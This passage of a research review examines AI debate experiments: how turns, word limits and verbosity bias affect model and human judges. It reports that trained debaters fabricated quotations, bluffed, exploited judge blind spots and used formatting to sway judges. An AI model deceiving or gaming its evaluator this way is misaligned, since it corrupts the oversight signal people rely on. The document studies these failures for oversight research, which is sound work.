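Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. They expected this judge to be unable to solve most problems itself and to rely more on the debaters.

The judge's MCC was now most stable in ABA, followed by AB and then A, and the proposer's validation accuracy followed the same order. With the weakened judge, ABA nearly matched the accuracy that AB had reached with the standard judge. The researchers present these results as training curves and give no peak accuracies, so we can't give the exact gap.

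The weakened judge's MCC in ABA started lower than the standard judge's in AB, but the two declined at a similar rate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for maintaining accuracy than the starting level, although a low level slows learning. This makes sense because a judge that makes many mistakes can still give correct solutions more reward on average, and the proposer can learn from that average over many problems. If a judge's MCC keeps falling, the proposer is learning to exploit its blind spots, so the judge's rewards get worse as training continues. But the evidence is a comparison between two sets of curves that differ in both the judge and the number of turns.

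The transcripts give less support to the idea that debaters are more careful when they expect a rebuttal. With the weakened judge in AB, the critic mostly bluffed. It fabricated quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. If expecting a reply made the critic more careful, it should have bluffed less in ABA, but the researchers describe the first two turns of ABA as similar to those of AB. In its rebuttals, the proposer used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

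The judging did improve. In ABA, the weakened judge seemed to return to the mathematical details, while in AB the critic easily swayed it. So the rebuttal probably helped mainly by giving the judge an answer to the critic's bluffs, which made the rewards more accurate. The researchers call the better judgments and the proposer's better first turns a tentative point in favour of extra turns, but say the critiques and rebuttals were not what they had hoped for.

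ABA also takes the last word away from the critic, which may account for some of its gain. A four-turn format ending with the critic would help show how much. The result supports adding a rebuttal when the judge is weak, but it doesn't show whether a fourth or fifth turn would help.

### The same formats without training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training signal, tested the same three formats on other tasks by simulating training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then scored every debate. Choosing the highest-scoring solutions imitates what training would reward, and choosing from more samples imitates more training.

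On programming problems, stronger selection against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on grid puzzles. On proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs software can check, the rebuttal raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, evidently because it helped the proposer defend wrong proofs.

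Arcadia Alignment also tested whether the extra text alone explained the gains by giving the proposer, without debate, a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate did better on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but the longer thinking did better on Lean. The main test covered only 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet often got them wrong, but a second sample of 30 randomly chosen questions showed the same general pattern.

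In these experiments, selecting the most effective critiques and rebuttals made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy, which raises doubt about the incentive argument. Most of the benefit came simply from having those turns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary training runs, where critics that did not learn alongside the proposer gave results similar to or worse than format A.

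The difference may come from how the proposer improves. Choosing among 50 solutions to one problem can't teach a model a trick that works on every problem, such as imitating the judge's writing style. A fixed critic might cope with a proposer that improves by selection but fail against one that keeps adapting to it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that their method can't detect tricks that carry over between questions, and they plan to compare it with full training. The method is also hard to extend to longer debates because each extra turn multiplies the number of samples. Three turns already took about 52,500 debater calls and $500 per question.

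### Earlier training with one or two speeches

The first attempts to train debaters used hidden-passage debates with assigned answers, so training could improve the arguments but not change which answer a debater defended.

Anthropic (2023) trained Claude 2 on debates with one speech per side. Neither debater saw the other's argument, because in earlier attempts the models had failed to engage with their opponents and were not coherent enough for several rounds. The researchers hoped a debater would still rebut the most obvious objections in advance. Its reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, so a debater could gain by making the other side look weaker as well as by supporting its own.

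Later versions of the debater won more often, but judge accuracy did not clearly rise with the debaters' strength. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps in which the researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers. Both figures are averages over the same set of debaters, so the gain came from the judge. Every debate had only one round, so the experiment shows that researchers can train debaters without rebuttals, but not what a rebuttal would add.

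New York University's Alignment Research Group also began with single speeches. Judge accuracy increased with the debaters' skill, but it also increased in the comparison conditions without an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues, from the same group, then moved to two rounds of simultaneous speeches and made the reward for the first speech depend partly on the opponent's reply.

Each training debate branched into four complete debates. The model wrote two versions of its first speech, then two versions of its second-round speech for each of those. A first speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side over the two debates that followed from it, so a first speech that the opponent could easily attack scored lower.

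The researchers converted the scores into training targets with the formula

target preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (score 1 − score 2)))

If two versions of a speech score 0.70 and 0.50, the model is trained to prefer the first with a probability of about 80%. If the opponent's reply lowers the first score to 0.60, that target probability falls to about 67%, even though the judge still favours the same side.

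Training the debater, a version of Llama3-8B, raised judge accuracy by four percentage points and nearly doubled the number of words the debater quoted from the story. Training a consultant without an opponent produced no such improvement. The consultant's second speeches mostly repeated its first, and 98% of the material they quoted had already been used.

The rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Across all stages of training, judges were right in 77% of debates and 75% of double consultancies, in which neither side sees the other's speeches. Arnesen and colleagues also trained separate debaters for a single round, and judges were as accurate with them as with the two-round debaters.

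In the single-round models, competition also improved the arguments even though nobody could reply. A one-round debate looks the same to the judge as a one-round double consultancy. They differ only in that the debaters were trained to win against an opposing speech, while the consultants were trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. From halfway through training, judges were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the last consultant.

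This is the only one of these training studies to compare debaters trained separately for one and two rounds on the same questions, and the second round brought no benefit. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, was a much stronger model than the debaters but could not see the story. In the DeepMind experiments, the rebuttal helped only after the researchers weakened the judge, so the two results are compatible.

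## Word limits on each turn

A higher word limit per turn can make a debate longer without adding rounds, which gives the judge more to read but no additional rebuttal. Debaters can use the extra words for evidence and explanation, but also for padding or for more claims than an opponent can answer. Some judges reward an argument for its length alone.

Khan and colleagues tried to build stronger debaters with several methods, including critique-and-refinement. A critic model that could read the story commented on a draft argument, and the debater rewrote it. Debaters using this method won more often, but their arguments were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the debaters were arguing better or the judge favored longer arguments (verbosity bias).

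### How length distorts a comparison

Khan and colleagues compared debaters by Elo rating, a scale from chess on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Equal Elo ratings predict a win rate of 50%, and a lead of 100 points predicts 64%. The researchers recommend choosing debate prompts by Elo rating rather than judge accuracy, partly because a debater that gives up whenever it has the wrong answer makes the judge look accurate. This works only if the rating measures skill. If the judge favours length, a prompt that merely produces longer arguments gets a higher rating, so choosing the highest-rated prompt selects for length.

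In a tournament to measure the effect of argument length, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 each debated under instructions to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. Each combination of model and word target counted as a separate player, and the six players debated 291 QuALITY questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Ratings rose notably with the word target.

The rise in ratings shows that long arguments were more persuasive, but not that they were less truthful, because each rating averages a player's results over correct and wrong answers. The tournament therefore doesn't fully support Khan and colleagues' interpretation of the rise as a preference for long arguments over "shorter, more truthful responses". In a hidden-passage debate, an extra 200 words can also hold several more quotes, which a judge who can't see the story has good reason to value. To isolate a bias toward length, researchers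 need arguments that differ in length but not in content.

A length bonus affects judge accuracy only when the two debaters write different amounts. An honest debater with a 100-point lead at equal length wins 64% of debates. With the same evidence, its win rate falls to 50% if the dishonest debater writes enough extra text to gain 100 points, and rises to 76% if the honest debater writes the extra text instead.

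Khan and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between copies of one model, whose arguments tend to be about equally long, so most of the advantage from length would cancel out. Length bias is a larger risk in comparisons between different models, between prompts, or between debate and consultancy. Training adds another risk, because a debater that earns more reward for longer arguments will learn to write more. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward models, trained to imitate human ratings, scored longer responses higher even when the extra text did not make them more helpful.

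### Newer judges and length

The tournament used a judge from 2023. Researchers have since tested many newer models as judges of ordinary answers, and their results disagree.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models as judges on 50 pairs of answers, where one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge picked the longer answer minus the share where it picked the shorter one. A second test paired plain prose with a markdown version of the same content.

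| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a score can be as high as 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured longer answers, while the scores of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with no preference. Soumik states in a summary of the findings that all five models preferred concise answers, which contradicts these figures.

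The second column matters for debate because a word limit doesn't restrict formatting. Two people who looked at 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A debater can therefore gain votes from models like these by using bullet points and bold type while staying within its word limit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues saw a trained debater start using bold type and capital letters in its rebuttals.

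*Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reports almost no length preference. All 21 judges in its bias tests scored below 0.011 for length bias on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and 17 scored below 0.005. The researchers caution that they used one rubric and one fixed way of measuring length differences, and they don't claim that the bias has disappeared on other tasks.

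The two studies may disagree because they used different judges or different measures. Another likely reason is that ordinary answers differ in quality, so the judge can consider more than length, while Soumik's pairs differed in little except length. *AudioJudge* (2025), which tested models that judge spoken answers, supports this explanation. When people had rated two answers as tied, every model favoured the longer one. Yet GPT-4o-Audio's rankings had a correlation above 0.9 with human rankings, because ties made up only about 20% of the data. Debates are more like the ties, since equally able debaters argue for the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. A small preference for length could therefore decide a larger share of debates than of chatbot comparisons.

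Some models prefer short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It used a language model to rewrite solutions to be two to three times longer with the same final answer, then measured how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one. It also tested a correction that alters the reward model to remove its length bias.

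| Reward model | Correct solution short | Short, after correction | Correct solution long | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did far better when the correct solution was long, and the other four models did better when it was short. The correction mostly fixed the three models with the largest preference for short solutions. But DeBERTa fell below the 50% that guessing would give, so its apparent skill had come almost entirely from preferring long answers.

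None of these studies tested judges on debates, but they show that a researcher can't infer the direction of a judge's bias from its age or its maker. To test for the bias directly, a researcher could have the judge read the same debate twice, once with one side's arguments padded.

### Enforcing the limit

Khan and colleagues concluded that asking for a certain length was not enough. They enforced the limit on every turn as follows:

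1. The prompt asks the debater for an argument of 100 words.
2. The debater writes three drafts for each one the experiment needs. In the main experiments, which chose the best of 16 drafts, that comes to 48 drafts per turn.
3. Software rejects any draft that doesn't mark off its public argument from its private reasoning, or whose argument has fewer than 70 or more than 150 words.
4. If fewer than 16 drafts remain, the software makes up the number from the rejected ones, after shortening any that are too long.
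5. The preference model chooses the draft most likely to persuade the judge.

A three-round debate has six turns, so it took 288 drafts. Each step can also affect which arguments the judge reads.

Models differ in how closely they follow the 100-word target. GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to it, while Claude 2.1 varied more and sometimes went 70 words over, so a tournament between the two partly compares how well they follow instructions. In critique-and-refinement, when the critic could list five points, debaters tried to address them all and ignored the word limit. The researchers therefore restricted the critic to two points and 150 words.

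Khan and colleagues chose the limits of 70 and 150 words after looking at how the models' lengths varied. One debater can still write more than twice as much as the other, so some verbosity bias can remain. The preference model in the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo, may have added to this bias by tending to choose the longer of the acceptable drafts, since it had favoured longer arguments in the tournament. The effect was probably small for GPT-4-Turbo debaters because most of their drafts were near 100 words. Debaters using critique-and-refinement still wrote longer arguments than others after the filter.

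Rejecting drafts by length can also change the content of the debate. An argument with two long quotes is more likely to exceed 150 words, so the filter may remove some of the best-supported drafts. A minimum length would remove drafts in which the debater concedes in a sentence or two, so the debater arguing for the wrong answer would appear to concede less often than it would without the filter.

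Writing three drafts for each one needed is enough if at least a third of them pass on average. A debater that needs 16 drafts writes 48. If half pass, it has about 24 to choose from, but if only a quarter pass, it has about 12 and must use four rejected drafts. A debater that writes one argument per turn has only three drafts, and if each has a half chance of passing, all three fail in about one turn out of eight. Truncation therefore mostly affects the models that are worst at following the word target.

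Truncation removes the end of an argument, which may contain its conclusion or best evidence. If the cut falls inside a quote, the software closes the quote so that it can still check what remains. This can mislead the judge. For example, if a story says "He was a hero, or so he told everyone" and the cut comes after "hero", the remaining words match the story exactly, so the judge sees a verified quote that implies the opposite of the full sentence.

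The software also adds a note that it has truncated the argument, and a judge may view the debater less favorably because of it. In another of Soumik's tests, on 25 pairs in which one answer was a truncated copy of the other, all five models preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The preference model would probably also favor complete drafts, so few truncated ones should reach the judge while complete ones are available. Truncation can't lengthen a draft, so one that is too short can enter the pool unchanged, which makes the 70-word minimum less strict than the 150-word maximum.

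Other researchers used simpler methods to limit length. Kenton and colleagues asked debaters not to exceed 150 words, and told them that a short paragraph and one quoted passage take about 100 words. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 debaters 500 characters per turn, or roughly 85 words. The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study had a limit of 750 characters and could edit a speech until it fitted, which avoids both rejection and truncation.

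A researcher can also set no word limit and correct for length afterwards. Chatbot evaluations do this by estimating what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long, or by comparing each answer with a reference of similar length. Such corrections can make a tournament fairer, but they come too late to help a judge who has read an overlong argument or to keep a debater from learning, through its reward, to write one.

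*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes an analysis that found longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. To the extent that this is true of debates, a word limit removes useful evidence along with the padding.

### Short and long arguments with human judges

Khan and colleagues also tested argument length with human judges. Before their main human study, they ran seven smaller experiments over five weeks, and the first four had no enforced word limit. The fifth compared short arguments of 80 to 110 words with long ones of 300 to 350. A debate of the usual three rounds has 480 to 660 words with short arguments and 1,800 to 2,100 with long ones. Judges read finished transcripts and could not ask the debaters questions. They gave 578 judgements on 32 questions.

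In all the experiments where judges read finished debates, their accuracy was between 86% and 92%. If that range holds for the short and long versions separately, more than tripling the length changed accuracy by at most six percentage points. The experiment was too small to measure a difference of that size. If the judgements were spread evenly over debate and consultancy at each length, each combination of format and length had about 145 judgements. The standard error of the difference in accuracy between short and long debates would then be nearly four points, and larger in practice because many judgements were about the same question.

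Judges also had little room to improve. People who read the whole story with no time limit answer about 89% of the difficult QuALITY questions correctly, and Khan and colleagues expect a somewhat higher figure for the clearer questions they selected. Because judges were already close to this maximum, arguments of about 95 words may have contained most of what they needed. The result could be different for harder questions.

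The rise in Elo with length therefore doesn't show how longer arguments affect human judges. Another experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests that people may be persuaded by different things than model judges are. It used two weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 that model judges rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 that they rated −60. A gap of 139 points predicts that the stronger debater will win 69% of debates, but human judges were about equally accurate whichever model wrote the debates. Most of the human judges said longer arguments were easier to judge, but that doesn't show they judged them more accurately.

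### Doubling the consultant's limit

Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's word limit so that debate could not win merely by giving the judge more to read. Khan and colleagues first did the same in their sixth human experiment, which produced 318 judgements on 16 questions, and debate still led. So the longer transcript was not the only reason for debate's advantage in the earlier experiments. The sixth experiment can't show how much length had contributed, because it also used new questions, a different debater prompt and a different method of improving the debaters' arguments.

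Their main study kept the doubled limit and is stronger evidence, with 953 judgements on 47 questions. They also set the consultant's target at 200 words per turn and accepted 140 to 300, double the debaters' target and range. A typical transcript therefore had about 600 words of expert text in both formats. Judges who read finished transcripts were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.001).

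Kenton and colleagues gave consultants and debaters the same limit of 150 words a turn, so over three rounds a debate could have 900 words and a consultancy 450, excluding the judge's questions. Some of debate's advantage over consultancy in their results could come from the extra text. However, accuracy did not change significantly when they cut both formats from three rounds to one, so doubling the consultant's limit would probably not have closed the gap.

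Even when debate and consultancy transcripts have the same total length, the judge reads a different mix of arguments. In each round of Khan and colleagues' debates, the judge sees up to 150 words for each answer, while in consultancy the judge sees up to 300 words for one answer and none for the other. With a single consultant, no word limit can match debate on both total text and text per answer. Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy can match both, because two consultants argue separately, one for each answer.

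The doubled limit may also fail to help the judge, because it gives a dishonest consultant more space too. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges believed dishonest human consultants 40% of the time and were 74% accurate overall. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges must have believed about 88% of the honest ones. If longer speeches made both kinds five percentage points more convincing, judges would believe 93% of honest consultants and 45% of dishonest ones, and accuracy would still be ½ × (0.93 + 0.55) = 74%.

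### How much of the limit debaters use

Transcripts can differ in length even under equal limits, because debaters and consultants may not use all the space. Michael and colleagues recorded how much text and new quotation each side produced per round. The limits were always 1,500 characters of text and 500 of quotes, which two debaters shared or one consultant had alone. GPT-4 wrote the speeches in the AI conditions.

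| Format | Characters per round | Share of the text limit | New quotes per round | Share of the quote limit | Quoted text that was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 1,319 | 88% | 362 | 72% | 3% |
| Human consultancy | 1,004 | 67% | 402 | 80% | 2% |
| AI debate | 1,188 | 79% | 127 | 25% | 35% |
| AI consultancy | 926 | 62% | 169 | 34% | 26% |

Both human and AI consultants left at least a third of their text limit unused. Per round, they wrote about three quarters as much as a pair of debaters but provided more new quotes. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants need more evidence because nobody challenges their claims, so the judge has less reason to trust them. In a debate, an opponent's failure to refute a claim makes it more credible even without a quote.

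Consultancies also lasted longer, averaging 4.0 rounds against 2.7 for human debates. This matches Michael and colleagues' description of debates as 68% as long as consultancies. Multiplying rounds by characters per round gives about 3,560 characters of expert text for a human debate and 4,020 for a human consultancy, so by that measure the debate was nearly 90% as long. The difference in evidence was larger, with about 980 characters of the story revealed in a debate and 1,610 in a consultancy. Human judges were more accurate with debate even though they saw less of the story.

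The GPT-4 debaters used most of their text limit but only a quarter of their quote limit. They quoted about 195 characters per round, including repeated quotes, and wrote roughly 990 in their own words. Human debaters wrote about 950 characters of their own but quoted much more evidence.

Telling debaters not to repeat quotes may not be enough to stop them. Khan and colleagues told their debaters that repeating a quote brought no advantage and that they should always introduce more, yet repetition remained a common fault. Within the same word limit, stronger debaters relied on longer quotes that passed the software's check, while weaker debaters more often repeated quotes or made them up.

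A higher text limit would probably have let GPT-4 write more prose without adding much evidence, since it already had unused quote space. Human debaters used nearly three quarters of their quote limit on average, so a higher quote limit is more likely to have brought new evidence into their debates.

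## How much transcript a judge can use

A longer transcript helps only if the honest debater puts useful evidence into it and the judge notices that evidence. Suppose a single passage in the story settles the question. Then

chance that the judge uses the passage = chance that the honest debater shows it × chance that the judge notices it

In short debates, the honest debater might show the passage 60% of the time and the judge might notice it 95% of those times, so the judge would use it in 57% of debates. In longer debates, the two figures might be 80% and 85%, so the judge would use it in 68%. In still longer debates, they might be 90% and 60%, so the judge would use it in only 54%.

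These figures are only an illustration, since none of the debate experiments measured both chances at several lengths. But researchers have reviewed wrong verdicts and recorded which step failed.

### Why human judges get debates wrong

Michael et al. and Khan et al. each read the debates that human judges got wrong and tagged the causes of the errors. Their reported percentages are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in the first study and 57 in the second. The table shows the causes that appear on both lists and relate to transcript length.

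| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge was inattentive | 38% | 25% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Debate was hard to follow, even for an attentive judge | 4% | 9% |

If judges had too much to read, it should show in the second and last rows. The definitions of inattentiveness differ slightly. Michael and colleagues counted clear arguments by the honest debater that the judge missed, while Khan and colleagues counted cases where the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence.

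One debate can have several tags. On the full lists, debates with wrong verdicts average about 2.4 tags in the first study and 1.8 in the second, so an inattentive judge may also have faced an honest debater who left out the best quote. Judges were tagged as inattentive in 9 of 24 wrong verdicts in one study and 14 of 57 in the other, and these samples are too small to show that the two groups of judges differed.

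In both studies, where debaters wrote roughly 600 words per debate, the honest debater failing to show the right passage was a more common problem than the judge overlooking it once shown. Longer debates could therefore have helped if the debaters had used the extra space for new evidence.

The tables cover only wrong verdicts, which makes inattentiveness look more common than it was. Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates, and nine of them (6%) ended in a wrong verdict with this tag. For Khan and colleagues the figure is about 3%. Perfectly attentive judges would have raised accuracy by at most those amounts.

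By the same calculation, judges made mistakes involving inattentiveness in 6% of all debates and 5% of all consultancies in Michael and colleagues' experiment, so two debaters don't appear to be harder to follow than one consultant. Inattentiveness appears in a larger share of the wrong debates (38%, compared with 20% of the wrong consultancies) because debate judges made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

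We also can't tell from these tables how often judges missed something and still picked the correct answer, but it happened at least once. In a debate about why a Russian agent in a spy story had sold small arms to some Cubans, the honest debater's opening quoted a line about a cache of small arms. The judge complained that the opening hadn't mentioned arms and gave the wrong answer a 70% chance. After the honest debater objected in the next round, the judge apologised for the previous week's lapse and finished 99% sure of the correct answer.

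In that debate, another round gave the judge a chance to correct a misreading. But the judge's remark also shows that days could pass between rounds, so judges in a live debate may have to remember arguments that a judge with a finished transcript reads in one sitting.

Michael and colleagues tried to make this easier by listing the quotes beside the transcript in the order they appear in the story. They also let judges comment between rounds, because judges in pilot debates without comments were sometimes left with basic confusions. Comments don't seem to be essential, though, since Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether they could comment during a three-round debate or only read the finished transcript.

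### What judges say about length

After their fourth experiment with human judges, Khan and colleagues sent the judges a questionnaire, and 16 of the 21 replied. The researchers had not yet begun to enforce word limits.

- 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 38% said length made no difference.
- 44% said it would be useful to have more than three rounds.
- None said they usually decided after the first round.
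- 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

At most one of the 16 judges found longer arguments harder, and nearly half wanted more debate, so these judges did not feel that they had too much to read. This may be because they relied on quotes, which a judge can find by skimming a long argument.

Khan and colleagues also selected their judges, starting with 30 and keeping those who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. Less careful readers might have given different answers. None of the judges had seen a six-round debate, so their wish for more rounds is weak evidence of how they would have coped with one.

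### Fatigue

None of the main analyses in these studies compares a judge's accuracy with hours worked, time spent on each verdict or the number of transcripts already judged. The studies therefore can't show when a human judge starts to tire.

Michael and colleagues asked judges to fill in a form after every debate. It covered the clarity of the arguments, the quality of the evidence and the soundness of the judge's own reasoning, but not tiredness or time. Judges often ended debates too early despite a scoring rule meant to reward them for continuing. The researchers suspected this was because the rule ignored the time and effort of judging another round.

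Khan and colleagues report more than a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 judgements. If both figures cover the same work, a judgement took at least nine minutes on average. Most people can read 600 words in about three minutes, so reading the transcript once probably took less than half of the judging time. The judges also had to weigh the evidence, state their confidence and explain their verdicts, and in some sessions they questioned the debaters. Cutting a transcript in half might therefore save much less than half of the judge's time.

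The workload in the main study was light, with 47 questions per judge over four weeks. Judges may also improve with practice while they tire, and the two effects could hide each other. Researchers could separate them by presenting short and long transcripts in random order, recording when judges gave each verdict, and comparing verdicts from the start and end of a sitting.

Parrish and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of time in their single-turn pilots, where accuracy barely changed between limits of 60 and 120 seconds. But they tested time pressure only on one question at a time. Carro and colleagues limited debate turns with people's attention in mind, allowing only 50 words a turn when a person discussed a debate with two models. They did not compare these limits with longer ones, and each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could tire from judging earlier ones.

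### The same debates before human and AI judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported the most direct recent comparison of human and AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of rival statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned such flights, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides for three rounds, with the two sides arguing simultaneously in each round, so a transcript had at most about 600 words.

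Each judge picked a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate, and then picked again. The researchers recruited 507 people through the online research platform Prolific and divided them among five conditions, including debate, consultancy and group discussion. The AI judges saw each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | p-value of the change |
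|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Debate raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points, and Carro and colleagues conclude that it helps human judges more reliably than weaker AI judges. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

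The human result is weaker than it looks. Judging by the percentages, the debate condition had about 92 judges, which gives a standard error of about five points. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is therefore not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. They also started below 50%, so if some of them had no idea and guessed again, their accuracy would have risen towards 50% without their learning anything from the debate. The final scores after debate and consultancy differ by nine points, with a standard error of nearly eight.

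The AI judges also had less room to improve, since most already knew the answers. One way to allow for this is to ask what share of the initial mistakes disappeared:

share of mistakes removed = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

This is 16.3 / 58.7, or 28%, for people and 37% for GPT-5.2. By this measure, the best AI judge with a significant gain used the debates at least as well as people did, and every AI judge in the table except Gemma finished far above people.

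Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model in the table, answered correctly 72% of the time before reading the debate, but did no better than a coin flip after reading a few hundred words of argument, which a person can read in three minutes. Two other small models also became less accurate, though not significantly. Carro and colleagues did not vary the transcript length, so we don't know whether one round would have reduced accuracy less than three did.

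Human judges did much better in Khan and colleagues' hidden-passage debates, where transcripts of about the same length raised their accuracy from 60% to 88%. Those debaters could show judges verified quotes from the story, while readers of Carro and colleagues' debates had little way to check a claim about, say, quantum computers. Khan and colleagues' judges also had training and months of practice. Both differences probably matter more than the number of words.

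### How AI judges misuse what they read

AI judges don't tire, and a strong one can read far more than a debate contains. Khan and colleagues' best model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it read the whole story, a median of about 7,000 tokens, and 75.6% of the time when it read only the debate, which was perhaps a tenth as long. Its lower accuracy on debates therefore came from what the debaters chose to show and how they argued, not from the length of the text.

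Weaker judges do seem to struggle with length itself. Khan and colleagues put complete example debates, marked with the correct answers, in the prompt before the debate to be judged. Each example was under 1,600 tokens. Two to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points, but further examples brought no gain or lowered it. GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate as the number of examples grew, though it improved when the researchers trained it on 569 debates with the correct answers. It could learn from debates but apparently couldn't use several long ones in its prompt, which fits its decline after the second round of a long debate.

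The other faults that Khan and colleagues found in model judges don't depend on running out of room:

- Verdicts sometimes changed when the two answers swapped places, although the arguments were the same. In about a quarter of such cases GPT-4-Turbo was still more than 98% confident.
- Judges sometimes believed quotes that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.
- They were overconfident in their verdicts. Human judges of the same debates were underconfident.

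Julian Michael also said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' consultancies believed the consultant about 90% of the time. This would explain the 54% accuracy, since only half of the consultants were honest. A longer speech can't help such a judge much.

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges a general belief before the debate, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it when the belief was false, and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true. Reading both sides slightly strengthened whichever belief it started with. GPT-5.2 also became less accurate with a false belief, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong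 reasons, so some of them may have been following the first instruction.

### More readers instead of more text

An experimenter with a fixed amount of reading time can also divide it among more judges. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six human judgements on the same question, weighting each by the judge's confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, which removed more than half of the mistakes. Pooling three votes from GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy by four points and removed 19% of its mistakes, and more votes brought no further improvement.

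The difference makes sense if people overlook different things while one model overlooks the same things each time it reads. But Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling human verdicts mainly cancels the judges' mistakes or the honest debaters'. If it mainly cancels the debaters' mistakes, part of the improvement came from the extra evidence in several debates on one question.

Pooling judgments helped people less in Carro and colleagues' experiment. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, a gain only three points larger than single judges made. When groups of people discussed a debate for three to ten minutes, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

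Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then one another's arguments over three further rounds. When the researchers required them to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and judges in the minority gave up their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. From the extra text, each judge mostly learned what the others thought. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those judges also had different invented personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models.

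## Fixed length or a judge who decides when to stop

Most researchers who run debates choose the number of rounds beforehand. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop. After every round, the judge gave each answer a probability, then either ended the debate or asked for another round. The researchers paid judges by the hour whatever the outcome, but ranked them on a leaderboard by their average score, which fell a little with each extra round.

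### The length penalty

The judge's score for a debate was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability that the judge gave the correct answer at the end, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right scores 0 before the penalty. One who reports 50% scores −1, and one who gives the correct answer only 5% scores −4.32. A confident mistake therefore costs far more than a few extra rounds.

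This rule rewards judges for reporting what they really believe. Suppose a judge thinks one answer is 80% likely to be correct. If it reports 80%, it expects

0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) = −0.722

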